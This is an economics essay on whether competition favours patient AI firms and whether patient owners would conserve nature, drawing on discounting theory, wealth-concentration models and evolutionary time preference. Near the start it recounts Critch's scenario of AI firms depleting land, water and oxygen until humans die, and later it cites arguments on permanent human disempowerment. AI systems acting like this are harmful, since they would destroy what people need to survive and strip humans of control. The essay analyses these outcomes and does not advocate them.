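# Does competition select for patient AI agents, and would patient agents conserve the Earth?

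## The argument in two steps and the ideas it rests on

In economics, a patient agent values a later benefit nearly as much as the same benefit now. Economists measure impatience by the rate of pure time preference, δ, which is the yearly rate at which an agent discounts a benefit only because it comes later. An agent with δ = 0 gives a benefit the same weight whenever it arrives. An agent with δ = 5% gives a benefit twenty years away a little over a third of the weight it would have today. Patient agents tend to save more, and savings earn returns, so they can become wealthier than less patient agents. In some growth models, the most patient agents eventually own all the capital.

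The same reasoning applies to AI firms, which are productive organisations in which AI systems make most or all of the decisions. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how an economy of such firms could go wrong. In Critch's story, companies adopt software that manages staff and negotiates deals, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, in what he calls a "production web", until they need nothing from companies outside it. Each pursues something like maximum production in its own sector. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually become depleted until humans can no longer survive.

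There is a hopeful reply to this kind of story, and it starts from patience:

1. Agents, AI firms among them, differ in how patient they are.
2. Patient agents gain share. Because they save and invest more, a growing part of all wealth, copies or control passes to them. (Any process with this effect counts as selection.)
3. So, given enough time, patient agents dominate the economy.
4. A patient agent does not ruin what it will need later.
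5. So the Earth is kept.

The first step, premises 1 to 3, is about which agents win a competition. The second step, the rest of the argument, is about what the winners do with a planet. Either step can fail while the other holds. Someone might accept that patient agents win but still expect them to strip the planet, or doubt that they win but think they would take good care of it.

The step from premise 4 to the conclusion is the weakest, because "what it will need" is not the same as "the Earth". In Critch's story, the land, water and oxygen are parts of the Earth that the firms don't need. The firms don't have to be impatient for the story to work. Even a firm with plans for the next ten thousand years could let the oxygen run out if those plans didn't require it.

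### Hanson's case for the first step

The economist Robin Hanson states the first step most clearly in his essay *Long Views Are Coming*. He treats history as a competition among organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future, and finds it odd that nearly all the behaviour this has produced is short-term. He thinks this is because planning far ahead is hard. Animals evolved to plan over part of a chase or a fight, and human foragers planned only a little further ahead. Farmers had to learn to think in years, since they needed grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations today can handle modest plans a few years long but do badly beyond that. Hanson expects competition to keep favouring longer planning until there are units that both care about the distant future and can plan for it. Their advantage should then let them dominate. He calls the date when this begins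 "Long View Day" and thinks it would be wonderful, because the future would no longer be neglected. He repeated the prediction two years later in *Abstract Views Are Coming*.

Hanson does not claim that patient agents would conserve nature. A future that is not neglected is one that powerful agents are working to shape over the long term, but he leaves open what they would aim for. He thinks there may be fights over those aims, and that failures of coordination may still lead to bad outcomes.

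This is fairly thin evidence, because it is a historical sketch with no model and no timescale. The trend it describes is also a trend in skill. Farmers became able to plan over a year, which does not show that they cared more about next year than foragers did. Hanson himself attributes much of the present trouble to bad plans and bad incentives. A failed five-year plan can ruin a planner's career, but someone who writes a fifty-year plan will have retired before anyone finds out it was wrong.

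One of his remedies resembles the AI firm. He suggests that if ordinary humans cannot learn to take long views, people could release some organisations from tight human control and let selection work on them. For example, investment funds could be free to reinvest everything they earn. He admits that he hesitates to create powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living humans, but he worries that refusing to do so would leave the future permanently neglected if humans discount it.

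In a companion essay, *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson argues that the further ahead an agent looks, the more competition limits what it can do. This is a problem for the second step, though he does not apply it to nature. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and make art, while someone who cares about the next decade has to keep a job and hold on to friends. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will almost certainly last the year but may well not last several decades. So an owner with a long view has more reason than a short-sighted one to avoid small permanent costs, such as keeping a forest that earns nothing.

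### Four things called a long view

Hanson's first essay touches on caring about the distant future, planning for it competently, living longer and reinvesting what one earns. Any of these can occur without the others, but they are easy to treat as one trait because they often go together in people.

A woman who thinks that a child's illness in the year 2300 matters exactly as much as one today has a pure time preference of zero, the lowest sensible value. Yet she may have only a few weeks to live, no money to save and no idea how to affect the year 2300.

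A long planning horizon is the ability to plan competently far ahead. An actuary might be able to set out a pension fund's obligations for the next seventy years, yet spend her own salary before the month is over because she always prefers to have things now, even though she will live about as long as anyone else. Similarly, an AI system that can complete a year-long project has a long planning horizon, but its δ could have any value.

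An agent can live long without having the other traits. As Hanson himself remarks, "even immortals can prioritize the short run". An immortal might spend each day's income on that day's pleasures and never plan more than a few days ahead.

Fear can lead people to save a lot. A household that expects a layoff in the spring may put away half its wages all winter, even if it cares about nothing beyond the summer. Economists call this precautionary saving. To account for this, Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, advised the UK Treasury to lower its discount rate by half a percentage point, because the prospect of rare, severe downturns gives people a strong motive to save.

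The hopeful argument depends specifically on low δ, but selection acts on δ only through agents' behavior. An agent that saves out of fear can accumulate wealth as fast as one that saves because it is patient. So if AI firms that save heavily came to own most of the economy, that alone would not show that they cared about what happens in 2300.

### The Ramsey rule

How much an agent wants to save also depends on how rich it expects to be. The standard way to put the two together is named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a paper on optimal saving in 1928:

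r = δ + θg

Here r is the yearly rate of return on invested wealth, and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption. The reluctance to defer consumption, θ, is how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. *Discounting for climate change* (Greaves 2017) explains the right-hand side as a threshold, δ + θg, that a project's return must exceed for the project to be better than consuming the money now. When investments return more than that, the agent gains by saving more. It then consumes less now and more later, which raises g until the two sides are equal.

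Suppose an agent has no impatience (δ = 0), consumes 100 units this year and expects to consume 103 next year (g = 3%). With θ = 1, the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to consumption, so an extra unit next year is worth 100/103 of an extra unit now. The agent will give up a unit today only if it gets back at least 1.03 units in a year. That is a return of 3%, which matches the rule: 0 + 1 × 3% = 3%.

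At 3% growth, consumption becomes about 19 times as large over a century, so this perfectly patient agent gives an extra unit of goods in a hundred years about a nineteenth of the weight of a unit today. It gives *welfare* in a hundred years full weight, but discounts the goods because whoever receives them will already have plenty. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, the same agent would discount future goods at 10% a year.

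The growth term is also the largest part of the discount rates that governments and climate economists use. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* calls it the "wealth effect". The Treasury's current rate of 3.5% consists of 0.5 percentage points for pure time preference, 2 for growth and 1 for the risk of catastrophe. In the core estimate that Freeman and Groom propose, pure time preference adds half a point and the allowance for rare disasters subtracts half a point, so the rate equals the growth term, 1.25 × 1.5%, or 1.875%.

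Greaves applies the same breakdown to the best-known dispute in climate economics. Nicholas Stern used δ = 0.1%, θ = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus used δ = 1%, θ = 2 and g = 2%, which gives 5%. Greaves attributes almost all of their disagreement about the value of climate action to this difference in rates. However, pure time preference (δ) accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between them.

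The rule applies to consumption in general, which grows, but a wild river does not become more plentiful as the economy expands. Its value relative to other goods may therefore rise while the value of extra goods in general falls. The Treasury includes this growing scarcity in the prices of natural services and does not change the discount rate, an approach Freeman and Groom endorse.

The rule also weakens the link between patience and saving, which premise 2 depends on. Suppose two agents both expect their consumption to grow by 2% a year. One has δ = 0 and θ = 3, so it demands a return of 6%. The other has δ = 2% and θ = 1, so it demands 4%. If investments pay 5%, the impatient agent wants to save more and the perfectly patient agent wants to save less. Greaves reports a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who found that under plausible-looking assumptions zero pure time preference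 would require people to save over two thirds of their income. Some economists treat this as a reason to reject δ = 0. Others keep it and choose a higher θ, which lowers the required saving.

Greaves lists Ramsey's 1928 paper among the classic endorsements of impartiality between earlier and later people. But in a 1925 talk to a Cambridge discussion society, Ramsey said of the eventual death of everything that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing" (quoted in Dasgupta 2023, *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*). Dasgupta favours an explanation he credits to the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk and the rate a society should use in the paper. Selection can act only on the rates that agents actually use, so a good argument that everyone *ought* to have δ = 0 doesn't support the first step.

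### Keeping an asset and caring about the Earth

James Lovelock, who originated the Gaia theory of the Earth as a self-regulating system, was a well-known advocate of the second step, though he based his argument on the machines' needs rather than their patience. He expected machines far more intelligent than humans to arrive soon. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, Lovelock (2020) tells readers not to fear them, because "initially at least" they will need the whole organic world to keep the planet cool. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he said the machines would join this work "in their own interests".

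That is a claim about instrumental value, the value a thing has for its owner as a means to something else. Final value is the value a thing has for an agent for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) gives the example of a wild plant, which may be useful in medicines and may also have a value that would remain if nobody needed the medicine. The entry calls this second kind "intrinsic value", an older term. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) uses "intrinsic value" for value that depends on a thing's internal properties and "final value" for value as an end. The distinction matters here because people prize a wilderness partly for being untouched, which is a fact about its history and not about its soil and trees, and they can still prize it for its own sake.

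Environmental care, then, means giving the living Earth final value. An owner without it may still look after useful assets very well. Conversion means turning a natural stock, such as a forest or a river, into capital, energy or goods, and this owner will refrain from it for as long as the stock is worth more to it intact. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley devised a thought experiment that separates valuing nature for its own sake from valuing it for its usefulness. The last human alive, with no one left to harm, sets about destroying every other living thing. Most people feel that this would be wrong, and usefulness to humans cannot explain why. Now suppose an AI firm finds a cheap substitute for everything a forest does for it, and could make a small profit by clearing the land. A firm that valued the forest only as a means will clear it, even if δ is zero.

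Something's usefulness can even be a reason to destroy it. Holmes Rolston, another early environmental philosopher, imagined collectors who wipe out a rare butterfly to raise the price of the specimens they already hold. A patient collector would have even more reason to do this, because they would look forward to more years of high prices.

Some philosophers reply that the distinction makes little difference in practice. Their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls enlightened anthropocentrism, is that duties to other humans are enough to justify protecting the environment. This is fairly plausible for humans, who need air, water and food. It applies poorly to machines, whose needs overlap much less with those of other living things, and the overlap may shrink. Lovelock concedes this with the phrase "initially at least". According to *Permanent Disempowerment is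 the Baseline*, an essay on the long-run position of humans among advanced AIs, technologically mature AIs would have no instrumental use for humanity, and the species now under pressure are those that take a lot of resources to preserve.

An agent's patience determines how much weight it gives to later dates, but not what it wants on those dates. The hopeful argument therefore depends on two separate questions. The first is whether competition among AI agents and AI firms favours low δ itself or something that looks like it, such as skilful planning or thrift. The second is whether patient agents, if they come to own the forests, rivers and land, would keep a living planet or only the parts of it they can use.

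## Why patient savers come to own most of the wealth

Rearranging the Ramsey rule, r = δ + θg, gives the rate at which an owner chooses to let its consumption grow:

g = (r − δ)/θ

If an owner lives off its investments and earns a steady return, it spends a constant fraction of its wealth each year, so its wealth and spending grow at the same rate. With θ = 1, that fraction is δ. Suppose two owners each have a fortune of 100 and earn a 6% return. The patient owner, with δ = 1%, spends 1 and reinvests 5, while the impatient owner, with δ = 3%, spends 3 and reinvests 3. The patient owner's wealth grows by 5% a year and the impatient owner's by 3%, so the ratio of the patient owner's wealth to the impatient owner's grows by about 2% a year.

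Suppose the patient owner starts with 1% of all wealth and impatient owners hold the rest. To reach half, the patient owner's wealth has to grow by 99 times as much as theirs. If it grows 2% a year faster, this takes ln 99 / 0.02, or about 230 years. The patient owner has only 7% of all wealth after the first century, but 99% after 460 years.

The gap in δ matters a great deal. A gap of half a percentage point would stretch the 230 years to about 920, and a gap of ten points would shorten them to 46. The starting share matters less, because it enters through a logarithm. Starting with 0.01% of the wealth, a hundred times less, only doubles the time to about 460 years.

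The economy's growth rate doesn't appear in the calculation at all. If AI raised the return on investment from 6% to 60%, the two fortunes would grow by 59% and 57% a year, and the patient owner would still need 230 years to draw level. In an economy growing by 30% a year, total wealth would rise almost fourteenfold in a decade, while the patient owner's share crept from 1% to about 1.2%. Growth that fast could not go on for 230 years, since output would have to rise by a factor of more than 10^26. So if owners differ only in δ, a burst of AI-driven growth would barely change who owns what, and most of the sorting would come after it. (What counts is the gap per calendar year. If a fast AI system discounted by its own subjective time, its yearly δ could be very large, and so could the gaps between such systems.)

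### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving by guessing that a society whose members differ in δ would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level" (quoted in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger 2013). His argument covered only an economy already in a steady state. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker 1980) proved the conjecture for that case. In Becker's model, households live forever, earn wages and cannot borrow, and each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before. The model has exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household spends exactly its wages.

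Patient savers come to own most of the wealth because the return on capital falls over time. Suppose again that one household has δ = 1% and another has δ = 3%, and that capital starts out scarce, with a return after depreciation, r, of 6%. Both households save, so capital accumulates and r falls. Once r drops below 3%, the impatient household would rather spend its capital than keep it. The patient household goes on saving until r reaches 1%, then holds its wealth steady. The return therefore settles at the δ of the most patient household.

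The winner only has to be more patient than its rivals. If two households have δ = 8% and δ = 10%, the one with 8% ends up with everything and r settles at 8%. Such an owner gives welfare fifty years from now about 2% of the weight it gives welfare today. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, because its fourth premise needs owners who are patient in absolute terms. Competition among AI firms could favour patience for centuries and still leave the economy with an owner that gives almost no weight to welfare a hundred years ahead.

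Becker's theorem describes the steady state, but doesn't show that an economy gets there. In models that divide time into separate periods, it sometimes doesn't. Mitra and Sorger review examples in which capital cycles forever or moves chaotically, and one in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. They also prove that in continuous time, which Ramsey had used, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time from any starting point, and the economy converges to Becker's steady state. The oscillations therefore seem to come from dividing time into periods, and are a fairly weak reason to doubt the result.

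Letting people borrow makes the outcome more extreme. In *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* (Becker, Borissov and Dubey, 2015), households can borrow against a set number of years of future wages. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and holds everyone else's debt, and the others have borrowed as much as they can. The more years of wages these households can borrow against, the less they consume in the long run, because more of their wages go to the lender.

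### Patience is one trait among several

So far the owners have had the same θ, the reluctance to defer consumption. If θ varies as well, a patient owner can lose. Compare an owner with δ = 1% and θ = 2 with an owner who has δ = 3% and θ = 1. Their wealth grows at these yearly rates:

| Return on investment (r) | Patient owner (δ = 1%, θ = 2) | Less patient owner (δ = 3%, θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 0% |
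| 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 7% |
| 30% | 14.5% | 27% |

Whenever r exceeds 5%, the less patient owner grows faster, because the patient owner's higher θ makes it spend more of its income. In this case, a higher return speeds up the shift in wealth. At r = 30%, the less patient owner would go from 1% of the wealth to half in only 37 years. Rapid growth therefore selects strongly for low θ but only weakly for low δ. An owner with very low θ cares little whether it consumes in lean years or rich ones, and will put off consumption as long as the return is good.

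Financial economists have studied the same race to find out whether markets weed out investors with false beliefs. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, combines an investor's patience, attitude to risk and accuracy into one number, the survival index, and shows that only the investor with the lowest index survives in the long run. Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, derives the index for a more general model. In its simplest form it is approximately

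δ + θg + a penalty for false beliefs

where g is the economy's growth rate. The first two terms are the right-hand side of the Ramsey rule, the return an owner demands before it will save. Apart from the penalty, then, the owner willing to accept the lowest return ends up with everything. In the example above, the two indices are 1% + 2g and 3% + g. They are equal when the economy grows by 2%, and above that the less patient owner wins. If the economy grew by 30%, a difference of only 0.1 in θ would count for as much as three points of δ.

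Muraviev also lets investors judge their consumption against everyone else's. When θ is above 1, the investors who care most about keeping up survive, other things equal, because they take more risk to avoid falling behind as the economy grows. In an economy growing by 3%, an investor with θ = 2 and δ = 1% that doesn't compare itself with anyone has an index of 7%. A second investor with the same θ but δ = 2% gives the comparison a weight of one half in Muraviev's formula. Its index is only 6.5%, so it wins. An AI firm built to keep pace with its competitors could accumulate wealth this way without being especially patient.

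Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) that when markets are complete, so that people can trade on every possible event, only discount factors and beliefs decide who survives. The discount factor, β, is the weight an agent gives next year's welfare relative to this year's, so δ = 1% corresponds to β of about 0.99. Attitudes to risk matter in Yan's result but not in this one because the two treat growth differently. In a companion paper, *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley assume that total resources stay within fixed bounds and warn that their conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly. The term θg also disappears from Yan's index when g is zero. Patience and accurate beliefs would therefore decide who survives in an economy that has stopped growing, but attitudes to risk and to uneven consumption could outweigh both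 in a booming AI economy.

Blume and Easley's index also measures how large an error patience can offset. Suppose two traders bet every year on a fair coin. One has β = 0.97 and knows that the coin is fair. The other has β = 0.99 and believes that the coin comes up heads 60% of the time. Their survival indices are almost identical. If the patient trader's estimate were a little closer to 50%, the patient trader would eventually take all the wealth from the trader who was right, and market prices would then reflect the patient trader's mistake. An owner who wins by patience could therefore be permanently wrong about important things, such as which parts of the living world it will need.

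These results also depend on assumptions about markets and preferences. Blume and Easley found that selection may fail when markets are incomplete, meaning there are risks nobody can trade. The standard models use one number, θ, for both the reluctance to defer consumption and the dislike of risk. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains that in models that separate the two, investors with distorted beliefs can survive or even dominate. One reason is that optimists hold more of the risky assets and collect the extra return on them.

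### The Kelly rule

Patience determines how much an owner saves, but the owner must also decide how much risk to take with its savings. The Kelly rule is to invest so as to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) gives an example about offspring that also applies to money. A risky option multiplies the stake by 4 or by 0.25, with equal chances, and a safe option leaves it unchanged. On average the risky option more than doubles the stake. But an owner that stakes everything every time will typically have as many quadruplings as quarterings, which cancel out. If it stakes half its wealth each time, its wealth is multiplied by 2.5 in a good round and by 0.625 in a bad one, which gives compound growth of 25% a round. Staking any other fraction would not make its wealth grow faster in the long run.

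*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) reports the corresponding result for a market with fixed betting rules. If exactly one agent spreads its bets in line with the true probabilities, its share of the wealth tends to 100%.

Patience does not make up for staking too little or too much. An owner with δ = 0 would never grow its wealth if it kept everything in the safe option, and on a typical run of luck it would do no better by staking everything each round. An owner can rationally take less risk than the Kelly rule prescribes, but it will probably end up with a smaller share of the wealth.

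### After full automation

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel conclude that in a world where machines can do all work, the Earth will go to those who start out richest, save the most, invest in the most Kelly-like way, and are best able to commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. They are writing about human owners, but the same arithmetic applies to AI firms.

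They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because for most of history capital has needed workers. A worker gets little use from a third hammer, so when the rich saved more, the return on capital fell and wages rose. In rich countries, the owners of capital have received only about 20 to 40% of income, and workers the rest. In Becker's steady state, too, the impatient households own nothing but still live on wages.

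Whether this continues depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, labour remains a bottleneck, and extra capital reduces the share of income that goes to capital. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports a σ below 1, at least for the United States. With full automation, σ rises above 1, because robots stay useful however many of them there are. Extra saving then barely lowers r or raises wages, and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital climbs towards 100%. In Becker's model, accumulation stops when r reaches the winner's δ. With full automation it continues, because r stays high until something else, such as land or energy, becomes scarce.

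Automation also removes the usual ways to build wealth without starting capital. Today someone who inherits nothing can save from a salary or start a company, and a family that squanders its fortune can earn another. Once machines do the work and run the start-ups, a family that spends its capital has little chance of earning it back.

Starting rich may also help savers earn higher returns. According to Trammell and Patel, the poorest half of American households own about 1% of the public stocks that households hold. If they all became two points more patient than the richer half, they would need about 230 years to catch up, as in the example at the start. But that assumes both halves earn equal returns, and large investors have access to private companies that small investors do not. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. With θ = 1, two extra points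 of return for the richer half would exactly offset its two points of extra impatience.

Two papers support the prediction that wealth will concentrate, though neither tests the role of patience. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that AI will have fewer owners than other capital, because software can spread almost instantly to all available hardware and the leading firm takes most of the market. In the model of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), deeper automation concentrates wealth further and faster. But the model assumes a link between concentration and capital's share of income, so it is weak evidence that the link exists.

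The last item on Trammell and Patel's list, commitment, may favour AI owners most. They note that AI agents may find it much easier than humans to bind themselves to a policy. The nearest thing humans have is a trust that pays descendants without letting them spend the principal. An AI firm with a fixed rule to reinvest 99% of its wealth every year would save exactly as an owner with δ = 1% and θ = 1 does, without needing a trust or patient preferences.

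Critics have mostly attacked the argument's assumptions. In *Dos Capital*, his reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions that are sometimes false or even absurd. A commenter below the essay, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and that AI systems will know more about them than human investors do, so the human share of capital may fall to roughly zero. The commenter also argues that humans will lose control of the state as it stops depending on them, which would leave nobody to protect their property.

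This is a serious objection to the idea that today's rich families will own most of the wealth in the future. It is a weaker objection to the claim that patient owners win, because the competing owners could all be AI systems. But it suggests that a trait other than patience might decide who wins. A gap of two percentage points in patience takes 35 years to double one fortune relative to another. An AI firm that spots the next valuable kind of asset before its rivals might double its fortune relative to theirs in a year, even if it cares nothing for the future.

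### What could stop the drift

In Becker's model, nobody new arrives. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) add a stream of newcomers who start with no wealth. They assume that capital and labour are substitutes and find that the economy settles into one of two states. Either the most patient still own everything, or less patient people hold some capital too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital moves the economy from the first state to the second.

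A tax on wages would spread wealth more widely because, like the other two policies, it tends to raise the return that savers receive. Newcomers dilute the holdings of existing owners, so the patient have to keep accumulating just to maintain wealth per head, and they will do this only if r stays above their δ. If r also rises above the δ of the next most patient group, that group starts saving too. However, these newcomers save out of wages. With full automation, a newcomer with neither wealth nor wages could be extremely patient and still have nothing to save. New AI firms would be in this position unless somebody gave them capital to start with.

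With θ = 1, a yearly 2% wealth tax that only the patient owner pays cancels a two-point gap in δ. A tax that everyone pays at the same rate leaves the gap unchanged. Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a capital tax whose rate rises with wealth. They think it would have to be global, because an investor can avoid a national tax by putting new investment elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If investments return 5% a year, it takes around a decade of redirected investment before the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. If they return 100% a year, it takes one year.

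Trammell and Patel also consider requiring owners to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year. US foundations already have to spend 5%, a requirement they expect to become almost meaningless once returns are many times higher. A foundation could then keep growing despite the requirement, but its share of wealth would still fall relative to owners who spend less. If it spends 5% a year, it falls behind an owner who spends 3%, whatever return they both earn. If governments permanently capped inequality, Trammell and Patel expect the future would belong to whoever has the most descendants.

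Human fortunes pass to heirs who may not share the founder's patience. If a founder's δ is two percentage points lower than everyone else's, their wealth grows by a factor of about 1.8 relative to others' over thirty years, which turns a 1% share into about 1.8%. That share stops growing if the heir has only average patience, and a spendthrift heir would lose the gains. The 230-year calculation therefore requires seven or eight generations with the same unusual preference, which may be why few families have kept gaining for that long. An AI firm that kept its goals through every upgrade would not have this problem.

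**Market power.** Becker's households take the return on capital, r, as given. This is an odd assumption when one household owns all the capital, because its own saving pushes r down. It could gain by saving less to keep r higher, just as a monopolist gains by selling less at a higher price. If it kept r at 3%, households with δ = 3% would no longer want to run down their wealth. The most patient household would still be very rich, but it would not necessarily own everything.

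**Expropriation.** An owner who sees a 2% chance each year of losing everything to war, revolution or a hostile government discounts the future as if their δ were two points higher. If every owner faces the same risk, the gaps between their discount rates stay the same. But a very large fortune is a more tempting target, so patient owners may become less secure as they grow richer than others. Piketty treats big wars as one of the shocks that reset the distribution of wealth, and Trammell and Patel warn that AI could make such resets rarer, for instance by giving rulers robotic armies that can put down revolts.

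Selection can also work too slowly to matter. When Yan put realistic numbers into his model, he found that markets were "excessively slow" to eliminate investors with false beliefs, even though those investors were certain to lose eventually. A two-point gap in patience works on a similar timescale. For patient savers to come to own most of the wealth, the gap would have to last for centuries, with no major change in taxes, property rights or the owners' goals.

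### Patience and wealth in people

The best direct evidence on people comes from Denmark, where researchers can match experiments with tax records. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) invited 27,613 people who were born between 1973 and 1983 and had lived in Copenhagen at the age of seven. About 13% of them (3,620) completed an online experiment in February 2015. Participants received ten blocks of points worth real money, and for each block they chose between payment in 8 weeks and a larger payment in 16 weeks. Over five rounds, the reward for waiting ranged from 5 to 25%. The researchers measured patience as the average fraction of blocks each person postponed.

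They then divided the participants into thirds by patience and looked up their wealth for every year from 2001 to 2015. When ranked by wealth among people of the same age, the most patient third averaged 6 to 7 percentiles higher than the least patient third. In middle age, the most patient third were about 215,000 kroner (around $33,000) richer than the least patient, a gap equal to half the median person's wealth. Education predicted wealth about as well as patience did. Parental wealth predicted it about twice as strongly, with a gap of 15 percentiles between the top and bottom thirds.

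Patient people might be richer for reasons other than saving, such as better jobs or richer parents. But three quarters of the association between patience and wealth remained after the researchers controlled for 70 other factors, including income, school grades, parental wealth and attitudes to risk. The association was close to zero among the poorest people and largest near the top of the wealth distribution. This fits the theory, since people who have reached their borrowing limit end up with the same low wealth however impatient they are.

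Wealth might also make people patient, since someone with money in the bank can wait eight weeks for more. To check this, Epper and colleagues used an older survey of 2,548 people born between 1952 and 1955, who had answered a question about patience when they were 18 to 21. Those who were more patient then were wealthier about thirty years later. The survey measure was crude, but the result makes it less likely that the whole pattern comes from wealth making people patient.

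The experiment probably didn't measure δ itself. Participants' choices imply average discount rates of 39 to 51% a year, and somebody who cared that little about next year would hardly save for retirement. The study is better evidence about who is more patient than about how patient anyone is. The theory in Epper and colleagues' appendix uses the same growth formula as the 230-year example, but for people who spend everything before they die. Over 35 years of saving, a two-point gap in δ would only about double the more patient person's fortune relative to the other's. That fits the modest difference in rank that they found, but it is little evidence about whether an owner that never died would end up with everything.

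## What selection through copying favours

Owners gain share by saving, but living things and computer programs can also gain share by multiplying. A gene spreads when its carriers leave more offspring than their rivals, and a type of AI agent spreads when the number of running copies grows. Timing matters a great deal because an early copy can make copies of its own.

Suppose type A makes two copies of itself after one year and then shuts down, while type B makes three copies after two years and then shuts down. If there is room for everyone, A doubles every year, while B triples every two years, which is a factor of √3, or about 1.73, a year. Starting from one of each, there will be 1,024 of type A and 243 of type B after ten years, even though each B makes more copies. B would need to make more than four copies to outgrow A, because A's line has four members by the time B's first copies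 appear.

In a population that doubles every year, then, a copy next year is worth half a copy now. More generally, selection discounts future offspring at the population's own growth rate, so if a population multiplies by λ each year, offspring t years from now count for 1/λ^t as much as offspring today. The geneticist Ronald Fisher noticed that this works like compound interest. In a passage quoted in Collins's *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, he describes a population's growth rate as the interest rate at which a newborn's expected offspring have a present value of one. A's two copies are worth one at an interest rate of 100%, and B's three copies are worth one at 73%, so selection favours A, the type with the higher rate.

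### When the space runs out

No population can double forever. What happens at the limit depends on which copies fail:

| Conditions | Type A, each year | Type B, each year | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space, no failures | × 2 | × 1.73 | A |
| Full, half of new copies fail at once | × 1 | × 1.22 | B |
| Full, half of all copies fail every year | × 1 | × 0.87 | A |

In the second row, A only replaces itself, while B leaves one and a half survivors every two years. As B spreads, crowding gets worse until two thirds of new copies fail. B then holds steady and A shrinks by a third each year. With no growth and no risk to established copies, it doesn't matter when offspring arrive, so the type that makes more of them wins.

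In the third row, B has to survive for two years before it can copy itself, and only a quarter of its copies survive that long. In general, selection discounts later offspring at the population growth rate plus the death rate. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) derives this rule from a simple example in which an individual divides a fixed stock of resources between reproducing at age one and at age two. Her line grows fastest if she gives each later birth a weight of p/λ, where p is her chance of surviving the extra year and λ is the factor by which the population grows each year. With a 97% chance of survival and 1% population growth, that weight is about 0.96.

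Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, point out that extra deaths spread evenly over all ages leave this discount rate unchanged, because the growth rate falls by as much as the death rate rises. So A still wins in the third row, where its numbers have stopped growing but the discount for a year's delay is still a factor of two.

So if computing power ran short, the outcome would depend on which AI agents had to stop. If running systems kept their servers and new copies had to wait for a free one, patient types would gain. If owners shut down old and new copies at the same rate, hasty types would keep their advantage even in a full world. (Open space may also set off a race for unclaimed resources, which rewards haste for a separate reason.)

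### How much discounting evolution gave humans

Several researchers have used this reasoning to estimate how much people should have evolved to discount the future. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled people who save for their descendants in an environment that can support only a limited number of people. In their model, selection favours people who act as if they were maximising the undiscounted sum of welfare per head over all generations.

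That is a sum of welfare *per head*, so it implies perfect patience only if the population is constant. If the next generation is twice as large, each of its members gets half the weight, so the discount rate on benefits to an individual equals the population growth rate. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to put this rate between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins adds that people in rich Western countries save much less than the model implies.

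Measured discount rates are also higher than the theory predicts. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates as high as 12 to 20% a year for people today. Over the roughly two million years of human evolution, population growth averaged almost zero, and data from modern hunter-gatherers suggest yearly death rates of about 1% for ten-year-olds and 4% for sixty-year-olds. Growth and mortality together therefore explain a discount rate of only a few percent a year.

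The anthropologist Alan Rogers tried to explain more in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). He considered a mother who can give up something now to benefit her daughter a generation later, when the daughter will be the age the mother is today. The daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, so selection favours the sacrifice only if the daughter gains at least twice what her mother gives up. Doubling over one generation means a discount rate of ln 2 per generation. With a generation of 28.9 years, as in Taiwan in 1906, the rate is 2.4% a year, plus population growth. Rogers thought this agreed reasonably well with long-run real interest rates. He also predicted that a 20-year-old woman would discount a five-year delay at about 6% a year, while people of any age would discount delays of more than fifty years at about 2%.

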